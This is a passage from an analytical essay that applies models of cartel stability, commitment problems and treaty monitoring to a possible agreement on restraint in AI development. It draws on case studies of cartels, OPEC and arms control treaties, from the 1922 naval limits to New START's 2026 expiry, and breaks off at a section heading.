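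The cartel can survive the boom by lowering its price until cheating is no longer profitable. *Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2002) points out that this model has no actual price wars, unlike the model of noisy signals. Instead, firms collude less successfully at some times than at others.

Bagwell and Wolinsky give a version with two firms that is small enough to solve by hand. Customers pay at most 1. Demand is high (H) with probability w and otherwise low (L). Very patient firms charge 1 all the time, and firms with a δ below 0.5 cannot collude at all. In between, they charge 1 when demand is low and a lower price when it is high:

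**p(H) = δ(1 − w)L / (H[1 − δ(1 + w)])**

If high demand is twice low demand and the two are equally likely, the firms can charge the full price in a boom only if δ is at least 0.571. At δ = 0.55, they have to cut the price to 79% of that level. They still earn more in the boom than when demand is low, but about a fifth less than at the full price.

The same reasoning applies to the running example. If every breach comes to light, the earlier condition for keeping the agreement becomes

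**T − C ≤ δ(C − R)/(1 − δ)**

At δ = 0.5, the left side is 0.7 and the right side is 1.5. If a boom raises T from 3.2 to 4.2 for one period, the gain from breaking the agreement rises to 1.7, above the 1.5 on the right side. Both parties then break the agreement, even though they know payoffs will return to normal in the next period.

The parties could save the agreement by asking less of each other while the boom lasts. If the gain from cheating and the benefit of cooperation both shrink in proportion as the parties relax their restraint, they can keep up to 88 per cent of that restraint. At 88 per cent, each gets 2.32 in that period instead of 2.5. Some commitments can't be partly relaxed. Rotemberg and Saloner also consider firms that can only collude fully or compete fully, and these firms compete whenever demand is high. In the running example, suspending the agreement during a boom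 does no lasting harm if both sides expect it and neither treats it as a breach. At δ = 0.5, the agreement still holds in ordinary periods as long as the parties expect to suspend it no more than 53 per cent of the time.

A boom increases the temptation to cheat in only some markets. A firm whose costs rise steeply with output cannot serve all the customers it could win, and in one of Rotemberg and Saloner's examples the cartel's price starts to rise again at very high demand. When firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge, higher demand can make cheating less attractive.

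A shock may also hit only one party, and only that party may know about it. Athey and colleagues model a cartel in which each firm knows only its own costs. Patient firms often do best to agree on one fixed price, because a rule that let low-cost firms charge less would tempt the others to pretend their costs were low. Less patient firms may have to let a member with unusually low costs undercut the rest without retaliation, since it would do so anyway.

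### Do cartels cut prices in booms?

Rotemberg and Saloner's evidence comes from three industries, including cars and cement. American car production rose by 45 per cent in 1955, when the economy grew by 7 per cent. A study by Bresnahan found that car prices that year were consistent with competition, while prices in 1954 and 1956, when growth was slow, were consistent with collusion. Between 1947 and 1981, an extra percentage point of economic growth went with a fall of roughly 0.4 to 0.9 per cent in the price of cement relative to other goods, although other economists had cited the industry for its price wars in recessions.

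Their third case is the railroad cartel of the 1880s. Its worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, when the railroads carried between 5.1 and 7.7 million bushels of wheat from Chicago to New York, compared with at most 4.1 million in the other four years. But low rates attract freight, so the price wars may have caused the heavy traffic. Ice on the Great Lakes is a better measure of demand for rail, because it kept cheaper ships away. The lakes were closed longest in 1881. But they were closed for 58 days of the shipping season in both 1883 and 1884, and of those two years only 1884 had price wars.

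### When the future is worth less

Demand in real markets usually changes gradually, so firms can often predict whether it will rise or fall. *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (Haltiwanger and Harrington, 1991) models firms that anticipate these changes. The gain from cheating is greatest in a boom, as Rotemberg and Saloner found, but firms find it hardest to collude in a recession, because a price war would then cost them little in future profits. At the same level of demand, they charge less when demand is falling than when it is rising.

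Parties that expect their payoffs to decline act as if they were more impatient. If they expect all payoffs to shrink to a fraction g of their previous level in every period, their effective discount factor is δ × g. Cooperation in the running example requires this product to be at least 0.318. The agreement can therefore hold under an expected decline of up to 36 per cent per period when δ = 0.5, but only up to 9 per cent when δ = 0.35.

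The next table compares several shocks, starting from δ = 0.5. The last column is the present value of everything a party would lose by racing in later periods.

| Shock | Gain from breaking the agreement | Loss from later racing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 1.50 |
| T rises to 4.2 for one period | 1.70 | 1.50 |
| All payoffs are 2.5 times as high for one period | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| All payoffs are 2.5 times as high from now on | 1.75 | 3.75 |
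| All payoffs shrink by 40% in each period | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| δ falls to 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

A brief boom ends cooperation, but a lasting boom of the same size does not, because it also makes cooperation worth more in later periods. Theories disagree about whether booms or slumps are more dangerous mainly because they differ on what a boom implies for future demand. Rotemberg and Saloner assume that a boom gives firms no information about future demand, while Haltiwanger and Harrington assume that firms can foresee when demand will turn. *Collusion Over the Business Cycle* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1997) covers both cases. In its model, collusive prices tend to rise in booms if fast growth is usually followed by more fast growth, and to fall if it is usually followed by slow growth.

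By this logic, a surge of investment in AI most threatens an agreement on restraint when companies expect the surge to be short, or expect someone to win the race before it ends. Companies that expected decades of steady growth would lose more if the agreement broke down.

The evidence on timing is mixed. The railroads' rate cuts just before the ice melted fit Haltiwanger and Harrington's theory better than Rotemberg and Saloner's, because the railroads could foresee harder times. Bagwell and Wolinsky cite a study of petrol stations whose prices followed a similar pattern. Dick found that American export cartels between 1918 and 1965 failed more often in downturns that firms could have anticipated, but found no significant effect from unexpected downturns. Marquez found instead that rapid growth in demand made international cartels less stable. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up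 Is Hard to Do*, report both Dick's and Marquez's results, but found almost no effect of the business cycle in either direction in their own data on more recent cartels. They suggest that the economic shocks in their period were much milder than those before the Second World War.

### A party that cannot afford to wait

The shock in the last row of the table lowers δ without changing any payoff. Suppose a company values next year's profit at 90 per cent of this year's and expects a 56 per cent chance of surviving until then. Its δ is about 0.5, and it keeps the agreement. If its lenders lose patience and its chance of survival falls to one in three, its δ falls to 0.3. Future punishment would then cost it 0.64, less than the 0.7 it gains by cheating, so it breaks the agreement.

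One such party is enough to end the agreement, however patient the others are. Levenstein and Suslow describe two ways this happens. The weak firm may cheat because it does not expect to survive long enough to be punished, or its stronger rivals may cut prices first to drive out a partner they can no longer rely on.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* follows 81 international cartels that the United States or the European Union convicted after 1990. In any given year, a cartel with a member that could not cover its interest payments was about 3.4 times as likely as other cartels to break up before the authorities uncovered it. This estimate rests on few cases, since only about 4 per cent of the yearly observations included such a member. Causation could also run the other way if a failing cartel pushed its weakest member into debt. Short-term market interest rates had no detectable effect on breakups.

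Market interest rates did seem to matter in a larger American sample. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) studied price-fixing cases that the US Department of Justice brought between 1961 and 2013, and found that cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high. Both results support the idea that impatience endangers agreements, but they leave open whether the condition of the whole economy matters or only the condition of the weakest member.

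### How long cartels last

In their 2006 review, Levenstein and Suslow found that many cartels collapse within a year, many others last five to ten years, and a few last decades. The table shows some of the samples they collected alongside the two from their own later work.

| Sample | Cartels | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| International, 1888–1984 | 54 | 7.3 |
| International, 1920–1939 | 71 | 8.3 |
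| Legal Japanese export cartels, 1967–1972 | 40 | 10.0 |
| International, convicted after 1990 | 81 | 8.1 |
| American prosecutions, 1961–2013 | 490 | 6.2 |

These averages depend heavily on how researchers count. The Second World War cut short most of the cartels in the 1920–1939 sample. Twenty-eight ended before the war, after only 3.7 years on average. Many cartels also break up and form again, and some keep meeting long after they stop affecting prices.

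Three of these samples include information on why cartels ended. The figures are percentages of all the cartels in the sample.

| Cause | 1888–1984 | 1920–1939 | Convicted after 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating or disagreement | 33 | 24 | 7 |
| New competitors or substitutes | 33 | 15 | 9 |
| War and other outside shocks | 50 | 42 | – |
| Prosecution | counted above | 18 | 60 |
| A member's request for amnesty | – | – | 21 |

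(The first column adds up to more than 100 because some cartels had several causes. In the last column, the cause is unknown for 2 per cent.)

Cheating causes a smaller share of cartel failures than cartel theory suggests. In the case studies of 19 industries that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, cheating ended fewer than one in ten cartels. New competitors ended more than a third, and disputes over dividing the market ended about a quarter. Many cartels survived even though cheating was common, and members often tolerated it.

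New competitors reduce the gains from keeping an agreement, which lowers C in the running example. Chinese producers increased their share of the world vitamin B6 market from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and the vitamin B6 cartel ended in 1994. An agreement among the leading AI companies would be vulnerable in the same way if a developer outside it caught up.

Prosecution can also hide the economic reasons a cartel ended. Since the 1990s, American and European authorities have offered amnesty or lower fines to firms that report their own cartels, so a member that wants to leave has a good reason to confess as well. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, already under indictment over vitamins, gave the authorities evidence about a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive. A large producer had refused to join that cartel, and it no longer had much effect on prices. Rhône-Poulenc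 did not mention its cartel in another chemical, methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market.

In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, cartels in which members who sold too much compensated those who sold too little were about one-seventh as likely to break up on their own in a given year. Cartels that had retaliated against cheats were about four times as likely to do so, although this estimate is less certain. Members who cannot agree on terms are more likely both to retaliate and to split up, so the estimate does not show that retaliation destroys cartels. Still, the pattern fits the theoretical result that compensation wastes less than a price war.

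All these figures describe cartels that were discovered. Cartels that fail within weeks rarely attract attention, so the average life looks longer than it is. As Stigler warned, the most successful cartels may never be discovered, which makes the average look too short, and a sample of convicted cartels includes none that are still running. Prosecution also ends some cartels, but it would not end a legal agreement or a treaty. We therefore can't use these figures to estimate how long an agreement on AI would last. They do show that agreements without an enforcer can last for years, and that many end for reasons other than secret cheating.

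### OPEC in bad times

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is a closer parallel to an agreement between states, because its members are governments and no court can enforce their production quotas. Levenstein and Suslow exclude such cartels from their studies because governments also pursue political influence and stability at home.

Bernhardt and Rastad (2014), in *Country Cartels*, try to explain some of this. They assume that an extra dollar of oil revenue matters more to a government when it has less money, and that it has fixed costs to pay whatever it earns. The temptation to exceed a quota is then high when demand is very strong, because there is more to gain, and when demand is very weak, because the government badly needs the cash. It is lowest in between. With the paper's illustrative values, if demand starts near the level where the temptation is lowest,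 a fall of one-third nearly doubles the temptation, while a doubling of demand raises it by only about a quarter. If either assumption failed, only booms would threaten the agreement.

Bernhardt and Rastad's examples fit the view that slumps endanger agreements. They date OPEC's two largest production wars to 1986 and 1997, when demand for oil was extremely low, so neither can be an example of the visible boom that Rotemberg and Saloner had in mind.

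For several years before the price war of 1986, Saudi Arabia, OPEC's largest producer, cut its own output to hold up the oil price while other members exceeded their quotas. It then raised production, and the price collapsed. A need for cash may explain why poorer members cheated, but the Saudi decision looks more like a response to a fall in C, because cooperation was worth less and less to the country making most of the cuts. The decision was also partly the kind of retaliation that a trigger strategy prescribes, since it punished members that really had overproduced and was not set off by a false alarm.

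Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, demand for oil was collapsing, and Saudi Arabia could not agree on further output cuts with Russia, which does not belong to OPEC but had been limiting its output alongside the group. Saudi Arabia responded by offering discounts and pumping more. Soon afterwards, the two countries agreed on much larger cuts than the ones they had been arguing about.

Everyone could see why demand had fallen, so noisy signals do not explain this price war either. Neither side had become too impatient to cooperate, or they would not have resumed cooperating so quickly. Slade's explanation, which Levenstein and Suslow describe in their review, probably fits best. After a large change in the market, the old terms no longer suit the members, and they fight until they have learned enough about the new conditions to settle on new terms. The slump may have helped them to agree, because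 it made an all-out price war much more painful. In the running example, if R falls from 1.0 to 0.7, the lowest δ that can sustain cooperation drops from 0.318 to 0.28.

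## Political shocks and shifts of power

Power may shift between the parties to an agreement, such as when one state's economy outgrows the other's, or within one party, such as when an election brings the agreement's opponents into office. In both cases, the agreement can fail before the shift happens. A party that expects its partner to leave next year has less reason to comply this year, even if nobody has cheated and the payoffs have not changed.

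### Promises that a stronger party will not keep

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states go to war when both sides would do better to reach the same settlement without the deaths and expense. One reason he gives is that states bluff about their strength and so misjudge what the other side would accept. The other is the commitment problem, in which one side would later gain by breaking a bargain that both prefer to war.

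Suppose a rising state would win a war today with probability p₁, and from next period onwards with a higher probability p₂. It would like to promise that it will ask for no more after it has grown than it asks for now, and its rival would gladly accept. But a stronger state can demand more, and the rival will then give way because a war would go worse for it than before. Both can see this coming. The most the rising state can do to keep the peace is to give up everything in dispute for the current period. By Fearon's calculation, that is too little to prevent a war if

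**δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²**

where c is what a war costs the declining state. For patient states the right side is close to zero, because one war costs little compared with all the periods that follow it. Even a modest shift of power can then make an early war worthwhile.

The two states in this model know each other's strength and motives perfectly. The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not an attack. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders watched the Russian army grow and expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint there, but everyone would have known the promise was worthless. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he does not think it caused the First World War on its own.

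### How large and how fast the shift must be

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in models of preventive wars, civil wars and coups. It rests on four premises:

- The parties cannot bind themselves to a future division of whatever they are sharing.
- Each can use its power to lock in a share of the future.
- Using power in this way destroys part of what there is to share.
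- The amount each party could lock in changes over time.

Say there is one unit to share in each period, so that the whole future is worth B = 1/(1 − δ). Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what the rising and the declining party could each lock in by fighting at time t. The rising party can offer the whole unit now. From next period on, it can credibly offer only what remains after it has taken the amount it could then win by force. Its best offer is therefore 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. If M₂(t) is larger than that, the declining party fights. Rearranging gives Powell's condition:

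**δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]**

The left side measures how far power shifts in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the amount the parties save by not fighting.

For example, suppose δ is 0.9, so the future is worth 10, and a war would destroy a tenth of it. The rising party's chance of winning is 40 per cent now and 60 per cent from next period. The declining party therefore expects 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 from fighting now. The rising party can credibly offer at most 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 5.4) = 5.14, so the declining party fights. If the same rise takes two periods, the best offer grows to 5.63 and the two can stay at peace.

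This calculation is generous because it gives the declining party the whole surplus. In Fearon's model, the rising state sets the terms, so the same 20-point rise would have to take at least four periods.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the commitment-problem explanation of war leaves out how fighting solves the problem. In the simplest models, the winner of a war keeps its gains permanently. If the winner's advantage fades, the loser can make new demands, and an early war achieves much less. The same doubt applies to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, which uses Fearon's theory to argue that states might attack before a rival develops superintelligent AI. An attack that delays the rival by a year or two secures little lasting advantage.

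### Changing the terms instead

An agreement can outlast a shift of power if the parties can change its terms. Suppose one party in the running example will soon be better at racing, so its payoff from mutual racing, R, will rise from 1.0 to 2.0. At δ = 0.5, under the existing terms, it would then gain 0.7 by cheating and lose only 0.5 in later periods, so it will break the agreement. Its rival can predict this and has no reason to hold back from racing in the meantime.

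But the stronger party would stay if it received 2.6 per period from cooperation instead of 2.5. The rival can give up that 0.1, since it would not do better by cheating unless it gave up more than 0.4. Giving up 0.4 is enough to keep a partner whose R has risen to 2.6. If R rises further, no division of the gains will keep both parties cooperating.

A rising party can also limit its own growth. Fearon points to the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make matching gains so they would have less reason to attack.

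### Lasting agreements are harder to reach

Parties that could all accept new terms may still disagree over which terms to adopt. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models two states that must choose between two deals, each of which favours one of them. They hold out until one gives way, and both are worse off while they have no agreement. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal.

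A party that holds out stands to gain the difference between the two deals over the life of the agreement. This gain is larger when the agreement will bind for longer and when the parties care more about the future. Patience therefore makes an agreement harder to reach, although it also makes one easier to keep. In one of the paper's examples, the expected delay is one year when states discount the future by 10 per cent a year. At 5 per cent, it would be two years.

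The result is clearest when only two deals are possible. If states can also choose a deal between the two and know each other's interests, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. But Fearon argues that states seldom know each other's limits, and that holding out is one way for a state to prove its own limits are real.

The model also implies that states will not bargain seriously over a deal they expect to fail. Instead, they may discuss how to monitor a deal, sign a vague declaration, or not negotiate at all.

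### An election that may end the agreement

A new government may leave an agreement whatever its partner has done. Let e be the chance that this happens in any period, after which both sides race. Like doubt about a company's survival, this risk lowers the effective discount factor, so cooperation requires

**δ(1 − e) ≥ 0.318**

At δ = 0.5, the agreement fails once e exceeds about 0.36. The next table also shows the case where the agreement faces a single dangerous election and is safe afterwards if it survives.

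| δ | Highest tolerable risk, every period | Highest tolerable risk, one election next period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 9% | 13% |
| 0.50 | 36% | 53% |
| 0.90 | 65% | 95% |

The risk weakens both parties' reasons to comply, including those of a partner whose own government is perfectly secure.

The prospect of an election can also make an agreement collapse well before the vote. If δ = 0.5 and there is a 60 per cent chance that the winner will leave the agreement, a party that cheats in the last period before the vote gains 0.7 and loses an expected 0.6, so both parties race. One period earlier, the only reward for restraint is a 40 per cent chance of cooperation after the election, which is now worth 0.3, so they race then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, as it does whenever the last period is known, so the agreement ends at once, even if the election is several periods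 away. If the risk were 50 per cent, the agreement would hold until the vote.

Real agreements are probably less brittle than this. Fearon gives little weight to such last-period effects because they can vanish if the parties are merely unsure which period is the last. Although everyone knows the date of an election, no government knows exactly what odds the others put on the result. Parties with a δ of 0.9 would also hardly react.

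### Why five agreements ended

Arms agreements are one way to test how political shocks affect cooperation, but looking only at agreements that ended leaves out all those that survived a change of government. The table separates four causes that often occur together.

| Agreement | Cheating | Changed power | New technology | Domestic politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1936 | Oversized cruisers | American rearmament | Minor | Treaty opponents won control of Japan's navy |
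| ABM Treaty, 2002 | None at the time | Weaker Russia, new missile states | Better missile defences | New US president opposed it |
| INF Treaty, 2019 | Banned Russian missile | Chinese missiles | Minor | New US president readier to leave |
| New START, 2026 | Russia refused inspections | Growing Chinese arsenal | New Russian weapons | US president wanted a different treaty |
| Iran deal, 2018 | None found | Fear of a richer Iran | None | New US president opposed it |

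### The naval treaties, 1922–1936

In 1922 five naval powers agreed in Washington to limit their largest warships. The United States, Britain and Japan accepted total tonnages in the ratio 5:5:3, and France and Italy took 1.75 each. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American figure but settled for 60. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew how low a ratio it would accept, so the United States had little reason to compromise. In return for Japan's concession, Britain and the United States agreed not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific.

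The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, and the navies promptly began competing to build them. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to stop this, but a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to smaller ships.

The Japanese navy was split. Officers of the Treaty Faction thought that Japan could never win an open race against American industry, and that a guaranteed 60 per cent was therefore a good bargain. The Fleet Faction, around Admiral Katō Kanji, wanted equality. After 1930 the Fleet Faction became dominant and forced leading supporters of the treaties to retire. Japan demanded equal limits in 1934, and the United States and Britain refused. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936, when the main limits agreed in London were also due to expire.

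A shift in power is a more likely explanation for the breakdown of the naval treaties than cheating. The United States had built fewer ships than the treaties allowed, so Japan's navy was stronger relative to the American navy than the treaty ratio suggested. In March 1934 Congress authorised the navy to build up to the limits, and Japan could expect its relative strength to fall back towards 60 per cent of the American level. Japan had also understated the size of some cruisers, but no country left the treaties for that reason.

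Fearon and Powell would predict that a declining power acts early, but Japan had no lead to lock in. Without the treaties, Congress authorised a 20 per cent larger fleet in 1938 and a further 70 per cent expansion in 1940. Japan could not match this, so the Treaty Faction had been right to support the treaties. Domestic politics therefore explains Japan's withdrawal better. Powell describes a similar case, in which a ruling faction prefers a fight to a settlement that would be better for the country, because winning would help it stay in power.

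The navies broadly kept to the battleship limits during the two years between notice and expiry, even though they expected the limits to collapse. They used the time to prepare. Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it was free to do so. Japan began designing the *Yamato*, nearly twice the old maximum size, in 1934 but did not lay it down until November 1937. A battleship takes years to build and is almost impossible to hide, so an early start would have gained little and alarmed everyone.

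Britain, France and the United States signed a replacement treaty in March 1936. It limited the size of ships but not their number, and it let members exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty did. By 1938 they had used this exception to build bigger battleships.

### The ABM and INF treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union gave up almost all defences against each other's long-range missiles in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because each expected the other to answer better defences with more missiles. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia was not cheating at the time, though the Soviet Union had once built an illegal radar and later agreed to dismantle it. Bush argued that the Cold War was over and the United States needed protection from smaller states such as North Korea. Missile defence had also improved, and Bush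 had campaigned for it.

Power had also shifted in America's favour. Russia's economy was too weak for a quick arms build-up, so the United States risked less by leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. At first this judgement seemed correct. Russia abandoned START II, a treaty not yet in force that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but the two presidents had already signed a new agreement to cut their deployed warheads. In 2018, however, President Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons designed to get past missile defences, and blamed the American withdrawal for them.

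The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It is the only one of the five agreements whose end was blamed mainly on cheating. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, but America's NATO allies came to share the American view. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested a missile of the banned type 16 days later.

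The five-year gap suggests that the violation alone did not cause the withdrawal. President Barack Obama made the accusation but stayed in the treaty, and President Donald Trump left it. By then American officials had grown more worried about China, which had never joined and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. The treaty therefore limited the United States while one rival was violating it and another was not bound by it.

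### New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The first Trump administration left office without extending the treaty, and Joe Biden extended it within two weeks of taking office in 2021, just before it was due to expire. The treaty allowed only one extension, so from then on both sides knew it would end in February 2026.

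In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START. It said that Western support for Ukraine made inspections impossible, but Putin promised to respect the treaty's caps and the Biden administration did the same (Breaking Defense, 2026). The limits stayed in place with much less monitoring. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times in 2024. Any excess was tiny, even though Russia no longer admitted inspectors and knew when the treaty would expire. This is further evidence that a known end date does not by itself set off an arms race.

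In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's main limits for another year, without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Hours later, Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated", said it was being "grossly violated", and asked for a new one (DW, 2026). He also wanted any future agreement to include China, which China rejects and Russia considers unnecessary (DW, 2026).

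Russia's suspension gave the United States a grievance, and some new Russian weapons fell outside the treaty. But neither explains why Trump turned down caps that Russia was offering to keep. The growth of China's arsenal explains it better, because limits set for two countries suit the United States less when it has to deter a third. A different president might still have accepted a one-year pause. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told the Senate that Putin's offer was "viable", according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*

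Diplomacy since then has produced little. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). By late September the Kremlin's spokesman was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this "woefully insufficient" and notes that no negotiations are under way.

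Fearon's bargaining model allows two explanations for this. The United States may be holding out for a better and more lasting deal, or the three governments may expect no deal to last and have settled for a declaration. Their public statements fit both. It is also not yet clear whether the old caps survive informally, because only ten months have passed and analysts quoted by Straight Arrow News expect that each side could add hundreds of warheads to its existing missiles within a few years.

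### The Iran nuclear deal

The American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 comes closest to a purely political shock. Under the 2015 deal, Iran accepted strict limits on enriching uranium, and the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted many of their sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, and no new technology had changed the deal's value. But Trump had campaigned against it, and he could withdraw immediately on his own authority because Obama had never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty.

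In the case of the Iran nuclear deal, the shift in power was only a forecast. Critics argued that Iran would grow richer without sanctions and that the main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years, leaving a stronger Iran free to do as it liked. This is Fearon's argument about a rising state, and it is a reason to doubt the deal. But people could already make the same forecast in 2015, when a different US president signed the deal.

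Iran stayed within the limits for about a year while the European members tried to rescue the deal, then retaliated by breaking them step by step from the middle of 2019. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, compared with the agreed limit of 3.67 per cent.

When the Biden administration tried to revive the nuclear deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that the United States would not leave again under the next president. Biden's negotiators could not give one, because no president can bind a successor without the Senate, and even a treaty would have left room for withdrawal. The talks failed for several reasons, but this demand shows how an election can damage an agreement years later. Iran had learned that the risk of a US exit was high, so any new deal was worth less to it from the start.

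### When a shock leads to cooperation

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. Important messages had taken hours to arrive during the crisis, so in June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

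The crisis probably made cooperation easier to sustain by lowering the value both governments placed on unrestrained competition. In the running example, reducing both sides' payoff from mutual racing from 1.0 to 0.3 lowers the minimum δ that sustains cooperation from 0.318 to 0.241. Racing also stops being the best response to a rival that races, because restraint yields 0.6 and racing yields 0.3.

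Negotiations over a test ban had begun in 1958, before the crisis, but had stalled over how many inspections each side would allow. The 1963 treaty avoided that dispute by not banning underground tests, the only kind that were hard to detect from abroad. Both countries continued to test underground.

The agreements also survived two sudden changes of leader. An assassin killed President John F. Kennedy in November 1963, and the Soviet leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev in October 1964. Neither successor had anything to gain by reopening a ban that required little sacrifice and was easy to verify.

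The crisis had the opposite effect on the missile race. The Soviet Union had backed down partly because it had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, and it spent the rest of the decade catching up.

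## What monitoring costs and what it detects

The calculations so far treated the chance of detecting a breach as fixed. In practice, the parties can raise it by counting each other's missiles, sampling the air or sending inspectors. This monitoring takes money and staff, reveals secrets to rivals, and leads to disputes over whether the findings show cheating.

### Money and staff

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the best-known inspection system, called safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites. In 2023, according to NEI Magazine, its inspectors spent over 14,000 days on site. The agency's regular budget provides roughly €150 million a year for safeguards, and some governments contribute extra money. The regular budget alone works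 out to about €11,000 for each day an inspector spends on site, including the cost of supporting laboratories, cameras and analysts.

New START allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year each. Inspectors at a missile base could choose one missile and count its warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design. By early 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and sent each other more than 25,000 notifications about their missiles and bombers, about six a day. Gottemoeller (2020), in *The New START Verification Regime*, called these provisions one of the treaty's most powerful tools for ensuring Russian compliance. But inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation three years later.

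Monitoring budgets are small compared with the cost of competition. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) puts the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion and leaves the monitoring budget out of its model because it is usually negligible by comparison.

Cooperation in the running example could survive much higher monitoring costs. Suppose monitoring catches every breach and reduces each party's payoff by m per period until the agreement ends. At δ = 0.5, cooperation survives as long as m is no more than 0.8, which is over half of what cooperation adds to a party's payoff. The limit falls to 0.2 at δ = 0.35, so the cost of monitoring matters mainly when an agreement is already fragile.

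### When inspectors learn too much

Coe and Vaynman ask why states so seldom limit their arms, when a deal would save both sides money and inspectors could reveal any cheating. In their model, one state might arm while another watches it. In each period they divide something that both want, and the first state can then spend k for a chance λ of gaining a new weapon. The watching state always learns of a success, and it notices a failed attempt with probability τ. It can respond with an arms race, sanctions or war, all of which destroy part of what the two could have shared.

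A deal rewards the first state for staying unarmed, using what both sides save by avoiding conflict. That state complies if

**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k**

S is the total saving, W is what the state would get from a conflict once it had the weapon, and V is what it gets if its opponent catches it cheating. The left side is the largest reward the state could lose, multiplied by the chance that its attempt is detected, and the right side is the temptation to arm. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum τ that meets this condition the transparency requirement.

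If spies and satellites meet this minimum, the states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise, the first state can raise τ by letting inspectors in. If inspectors learned only whether that state was arming, a deal would always be possible, no matter how fast it could arm or how slowly its rival could respond. With perfect inspection, the rival would have the same warning and ability to respond as it would without a deal, and both states would avoid the cost of an arms race.

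Real inspectors also learn other things, such as where a base is weak or how many missiles it holds outside the deal. This knowledge makes an attack or an arms race more attractive to the watching state, which cannot commit to not using it. The security requirement therefore sets a maximum level of openness, above which the watching state would do better to exploit what it has learned. If the minimum is higher than this maximum, the two states cannot agree on any level of inspection, even though both would prefer a deal to an arms race.

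The running example shows this with δ = 0.5. Party A inspects party B, and A's conduct is fully visible. B complies if A detects at least 47 per cent of breaches. B's secrets add L to A's payoff in every period when A races. A then gains 0.7 + L by cheating and loses 1.5 − L afterwards, so it complies only if L is at most 0.4. The table uses invented figures for what inspectors detect and learn.

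| Inspection | Breaches detected | L if secrets are kept elsewhere | L if secrets are on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Light | 35% | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Thorough | 60% | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Unlimited | 95% | 0.3 | 1.4 |

If B keeps its secrets off site, thorough and unlimited inspection both work. If the secrets are on site, light inspection detects too little and thorough inspection reveals too much.

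The severity of the trade-off depends on what the agreement limits. Plants that make the explosive material for nuclear weapons are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without touring a country's military bases. Building a bomb from that material is a small job that could be done at many bases and looks much like ordinary explosives testing, so verifying a ban on it would require far more intrusive inspection.

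### Evidence from three arms races

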